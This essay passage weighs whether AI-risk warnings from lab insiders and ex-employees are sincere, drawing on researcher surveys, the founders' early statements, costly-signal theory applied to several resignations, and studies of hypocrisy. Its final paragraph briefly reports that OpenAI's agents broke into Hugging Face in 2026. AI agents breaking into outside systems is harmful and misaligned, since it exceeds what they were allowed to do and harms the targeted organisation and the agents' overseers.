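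Two political scientists, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, tested the distraction theory in experiments published in 2025. They showed about 10,800 people headlines about AI catastrophes, AI's immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about the immediate harms, which concerned them more to begin with. This is good evidence about readers, but it doesn't show how legislators divide their time or what newspapers choose to cover, so the warnings could still distract them. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) is confident that AI will not exterminate humanity, but thinks the idea may help the movement against big tech, which would make the warnings a very poor distraction.

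Whether regulation keeps competitors out depends on which companies it covers. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI, which Anthropic endorsed, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that wanted to burden start-ups would not choose that threshold. But a company might still support a mild law to avoid a strict one. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 fits that motive better, since it would have overridden state laws on the most advanced AI.

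Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies to all these theories that such plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb". The evidence mostly supports him, because the warnings may frighten investors, put off customers and encourage hostile legislation. But companies sometimes adopt foolish plans, and a plan that hurts the industry might still help one firm. Alexander's point also doesn't answer Serazio, who doesn't claim that anyone planned the benefit.

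### Researchers with no shares in a lab

Alexander's second argument is that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside. He cites the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, which covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or severely and permanently strip it of power, and 72% said safety research should have a higher priority.

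The year before, 1,321 researchers asked about the same outcome gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Some very large estimates raised the mean. The median seems to have at least doubled in a year. Researchers may have become more worried, or the two figures may come from different versions of the question. AI Impacts asks several, and in 2022 the one about losing control of AI already had a median of 10%. Alexander doesn't say which version his figure comes from.

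The survey question is also broader than Hubinger's forecast, because it covers permanent disempowerment as well as death and, in the 2023 wording, sets no deadline. Someone who sees a 10% chance of either outcome over the next two centuries is much less alarmed than Hubinger, so the survey doesn't show that outsiders are "just as concerned". But many of the researchers surveyed would gain nothing from Anthropic's IPO and still think a catastrophe is a serious possibility, which is enough to refute the claim that the labs' marketing departments invented the fear.

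A critic can reply that academics have interests too. Some receive grants from technology companies or hope to work for them, and a possible threat to the world attracts more attention than a harmless subject. Marcus estimates that people who campaign about extinction have raised close to a billion dollars, if not more. But critics who question motives have to question them on both sides. The owner of an AI company has a more obvious reason to call its product safe than to call it deadly, and Alexander observes that LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

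Former employees have fewer reasons to promote the labs. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit that works on alignment. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Profit is a poor explanation for that answer, since researchers could lose jobs and funding in a slowdown.

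### Who becomes an AI researcher

A researcher with no financial interest may still belong to an unrepresentative group. Only about 15% of the people AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey completed it, and people worried about AI may have been more willing to spend the time. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the researcher who has led the survey since 2016 argues that people underestimate how robust it is because of misunderstandings.

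The Harvard study shows how large the effect of self-selection could be. Before a public event on AI risk at the university, the audience answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Their median answer was in the 40 to 60% range, about ten times the median among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. The study attributes the gap partly to who chooses to attend such an event, and partly to the later date, a change in the wording and the use of ranges instead of exact numbers. AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at conferences, so its sample should be much less skewed.

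The choice of career is harder to correct for. People who think AI will never amount to much rarely become AI researchers. Surveys of researchers therefore miss most of these people, who would presumably put the risk of extinction low. Selection also works in the other direction, because people who think AI research will probably kill everyone may refuse to do it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

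Selection is probably stronger at the labs. Anthropic's founders already believed that AI could become enormously powerful and dangerous, and they attracted employees who agreed. Hubinger and Marks's confirmation of Coxon's account is good evidence that people at Anthropic hold this belief, but the three aren't independent evidence that it is true, because they might not have applied or been hired if they had thought otherwise.

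### What the leaders said before they had companies

For his remaining argument, Alexander points to a strategy discussion that Amodei had in October 2013 with Yudkowsky and others who worried about superintelligence. A 62-page record of it survives. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and according to Alexander, Amodei didn't work in technology at all.

By July 2017 Amodei worked at OpenAI. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that OpenAI's safety team was just him and Christiano, with a third person about to join. He feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and he hoped to make them cooperate. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. In a passage that Alexander quotes from The New Yorker, Hedley recalls proposing a coalition of labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body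 like NATO. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how to raise more money and win.

Sam Altman also called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a February 2015 blog post, ten months before OpenAI announced its founding.

These statements are strong evidence against the theory that the labs invented the danger to promote their products. Amodei can't have adopted his fear in 2013 to raise the share price of a company he founded eight years later. The coordination he proposed in 2017 also resembles what he asks for now.

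They are weaker evidence about what the leaders believe today. A person can stop believing something and keep saying it, especially if saying it has become part of a company's reputation. Money could also affect which sincere beliefs a leader emphasises, and when. Amodei has long held both that AI could be catastrophic and that it could do great good, so he could stress either without lying. A critic who suspects that money affects his emphasis would do better to compare what he tells investors with what he tells legislators than to deny that he was ever afraid.

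The founders' early sincerity is also weak evidence that they were right to start a company. Many people worried about superintelligence in 2013, and those who saw reasons to build it were more likely to found AI labs than those who thought nobody should. The founders of Anthropic and OpenAI therefore come from the subset of worried people whose views on what to do also suited a profitable career. They may sincerely believe their warnings and still have accepted the case for building AI too easily.

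### What it cost to leave

An employee whose company approves of warnings can give one for free. A costly signal is an act that a sincere person would find worth its price and an insincere one would not. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 to explain why employers value degrees. Even if a degree taught nothing useful, it could identify able workers, provided that able people found it easier to earn. If C is the cost of an act and B is what a person expects to gain from it, the act separates the two kinds of people when

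B for the sincere > C > B for the insincere

A large sacrifice can fail this test. A fraud would also give up $1 million if he expected it to bring him fame worth $3 million. The test depends on what the person expected to give up and gain at the time, not on how things turned out.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. Alexander says the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. The New York Times gave a figure of about $1.7 million that June, and Kokotajlo wrote that the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He appears to have kept the shares because OpenAI dropped the condition after the news site Vox exposed it, but he could not have known this would happen when he refused.

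Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, according to Alexander. If he expected this to happen before he would have spent the money, $2 million would have been worth only about $400,000 to him, but the full amount to someone who was pretending. (The difference shrinks if he would have spent it soon or given it to work on AI safety.) A refusal that costs a believer so much less than a fraud is a good signal of sincerity. It doesn't confirm the 80% figure, though, because Kokotajlo was protecting his freedom to criticise OpenAI, and someone with a p(doom) of 20% and a low opinion of the company might have done the same.

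Hinton gave up much less when he left Google in 2023. He was 75 and had worked there for about ten years, since Google paid $44 million for a small company he had started with two students. Axios notes that researchers who had earlier resigned over safety, particularly from Google, presumably left after their shares had vested (become theirs to keep). Hinton also told MIT Technology Review that he was getting too old for detailed technical work. He might soon have given up his salary anyway, so his resignation is a weak costly signal.

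Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google in 2023 removed a reason to distrust him, because the company no longer paid him or had any say over his words. He also risked his reputation by warning against the work that had made him famous. This did him little lasting harm, since he won the Nobel Prize the following year, but he could not have counted on that.

The amount Coxon gave up is the hardest to estimate. Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before any shares vest, and he left after four. Alexander writes that Coxon was "likely giving up millions of dollars", but Coxon has not published a figure. If his shares would have vested evenly over four years, as is common in the industry, he would have received an eighth of them by staying two more months. For that eighth to be worth even $2 million, the whole grant would have had to be worth $16 million. The whole grant may well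 have been worth millions, but he would have had to work for years to receive all of it.

Either way, a cynic would have waited. The delay would have been only two months, and Coxon could have made the same speech after receiving the shares. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which will lose value if his warnings lead to tight restrictions on AI.

A critic might answer that Coxon gave up his shares to become famous. He appeared on television and told Time magazine that he hopes to do work like that of Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project. Publicity is very useful to an aspiring campaigner, and being able to say that he had given up his shares made him more persuasive. But he couldn't have expected so much publicity. Jan Leike was far more senior when he left OpenAI in 2024, and his post drew only about a twentieth as many views.

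| Who | What leaving put at risk | What the person kept | Strength as a costly signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | $1.7 million to $2 million in shares, most of his family's wealth | The shares, after OpenAI changed its policy | Strong |
| Hinton | A salary late in his career, and some reputation | Presumably shares that had already vested | Weak |
| Coxon | All his Anthropic shares, of unknown value | His OpenAI shares | Fairly strong |

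Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, credits Coxon with backing his claims by giving up shares, but complains that he offered no documents, specific incidents or proposal that a regulator could act on. She quotes the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who says that Coxon is "not blowing the whistle" on either company because he revealed nothing secret. Giving up shares can show that a person is sincere, but it doesn't make a vague claim more precise.

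### Critics who object to both staying and leaving

Critics told the researchers who stayed at Anthropic that real believers would resign. Coxon did resign, and two days later Marcus, who thinks Coxon's forecast is wrong, was defending him against attacks that apparently came from the political right. Marcus reports that people had spread false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and had called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Someone else had described him as an entry-level employee, which Marcus calls absurd because Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

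The complaint about his short time at Anthropic conflicts with the demand for sacrifice. An employee who leaves without shares must have worked there for less than six months, and one who stays longer learns more about the company but leaves with some shares. A critic who dismisses the first group as newcomers and the second as already rich dismisses everyone who could resign.

*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) makes a more serious criticism. Goertzel is an AI researcher who strongly disagrees with effective altruists about the danger of AI. He writes that Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House in 2021, before working on advanced language models, and that this London "college of political technology" had reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. According to a research group Goertzel cites, Coxon also received a $20,159 scholarship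 in 2022 from a foundation that supports the movement. Goertzel concludes that Coxon was already worried about AI when he went to work at the labs and later chose his moment to speak, rather than becoming alarmed by what he was building. He also says Coxon's fear seems "heartfelt" and his technical skill is real.

Alexander treats Amodei's early fear of AI as a sign that he means what he says, while Goertzel counts Coxon's early fear against him. Each has a point, because they are answering different questions. Someone who feared AI before owning any shares in it is probably sincere. But if that person would have left the labs frightened whatever they found there, outsiders can learn little from their fear about what is inside. A sceptic who joined a lab and left it terrified would be much more informative.

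Coxon worked at Anthropic for four months, which limits what he can know about that company, though he had about three years in the industry altogether. His tenure and his old scholarship don't suggest that he is lying. The timing of his announcement doesn't either, since a sincere campaigner would also want people to listen.

Most critics make only one or two of these complaints, so few of them are inconsistent. But a reader who adds the complaints together may wrongly feel that the case against the worriers is growing. If staying, leaving rich, leaving poor and having worried for years all count as signs of bad faith, then the verdict would have been the same whatever the worriers did, and by the rule of conservation of expected evidence, none of these is evidence of bad faith. Forlini avoids this mistake because she gives Coxon credit for the shares and names the further evidence that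 would persuade her.

### How audiences judge people who ignore their own advice

Psychologists have found that listeners infer a great deal from hypocrisy, perhaps more than logic justifies. In 2016 Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber published two large online experiments on climate researchers. Participants read about a researcher who advised people to fly less, save energy at home or use public transport, and whose own carbon footprint varied between descriptions. A large footprint greatly reduced the researcher's credibility and made participants less likely to say they would change their own habits. The effect was large whether or not participants thought climate change was important.

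The climate researchers failed to do what they recommended, whereas most people who warn about AI are making a forecast. In a second paper, from 2019, the same team found that a communicator's footprint also affected support for the public policies they recommended. This is closer to the AI debate, where lab staff call for laws. Communicators who later cut their emissions regained much of their credibility, which suggests that resigning from a lab might have a similar effect.

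Jillian Jordan, Paul Bloom and colleagues proposed in 2017 that people dislike hypocrites because hypocrites send a false signal. In their experiments, people who condemned a kind of wrongdoing seemed more virtuous than people who simply said they didn't do it. Participants judged hypocrites more harshly than people who lied outright about their own behaviour. But they did not think badly of "honest" hypocrites, who condemned something and admitted doing it themselves, though admitting to an unrelated fault didn't help.

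On this theory, a lab leader who presents the company as a model of caution should attract more anger than Hubinger, who said publicly that his employer had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Carlsmith, who admitted that his new employer might play an important part in human extinction, should attract even less anger than Hubinger. The theory also explains why critics care about hypocrisy even when it has no bearing on the risk, since they are judging whether the speaker deserves admiration. But the experiments dealt with ordinary moral failings, and people may be less forgiving of someone who admits to endangering everyone.

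In 2009, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published a mathematical model of how beliefs spread. People learn most of what they know from others, who can deceive them. Henrich argued that learners therefore look for "credibility-enhancing displays", acts that a person would be unlikely to perform without holding the belief. One example is saying that a mushroom is safe and then eating it. A person who is sure the mushroom is safe loses nothing by eating it, but a liar would hesitate. Henrich used the idea mainly to explain why religions with demanding practices, such as fasting and celibacy, can keep their followers' faith.

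In 2018, Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues reported the same pattern outside religion, among volunteers who promoted solar panels in 58 towns in Connecticut. Volunteers who had installed panels themselves through the programme recruited about 63% more households than those who hadn't. The researchers didn't choose which volunteers installed panels, so those who did may have been keener and worked harder at recruiting, but further online experiments supported the same conclusion.

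No published experiment seems to do this for warnings about AI. The Harvard study compared people's estimates before and after an event but didn't vary what they knew about the speakers' lives. A proper test would give the same warning to three randomly assigned groups. One would learn that the speaker still worked at a lab and held shares, another that the speaker had resigned and given up the shares, and the third would learn nothing about the speaker. Researchers could then measure how far each group's estimate of the risk moved and how much it trusted the speaker.

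Coxon's success doesn't show that losing his shares made people listen to him. Leike had also resigned, but his warning reached a far smaller audience. Forlini suggests that people were readier to listen in September 2026 because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and because Hubinger, who was still working at Anthropic, quickly agreed with Coxon in public.
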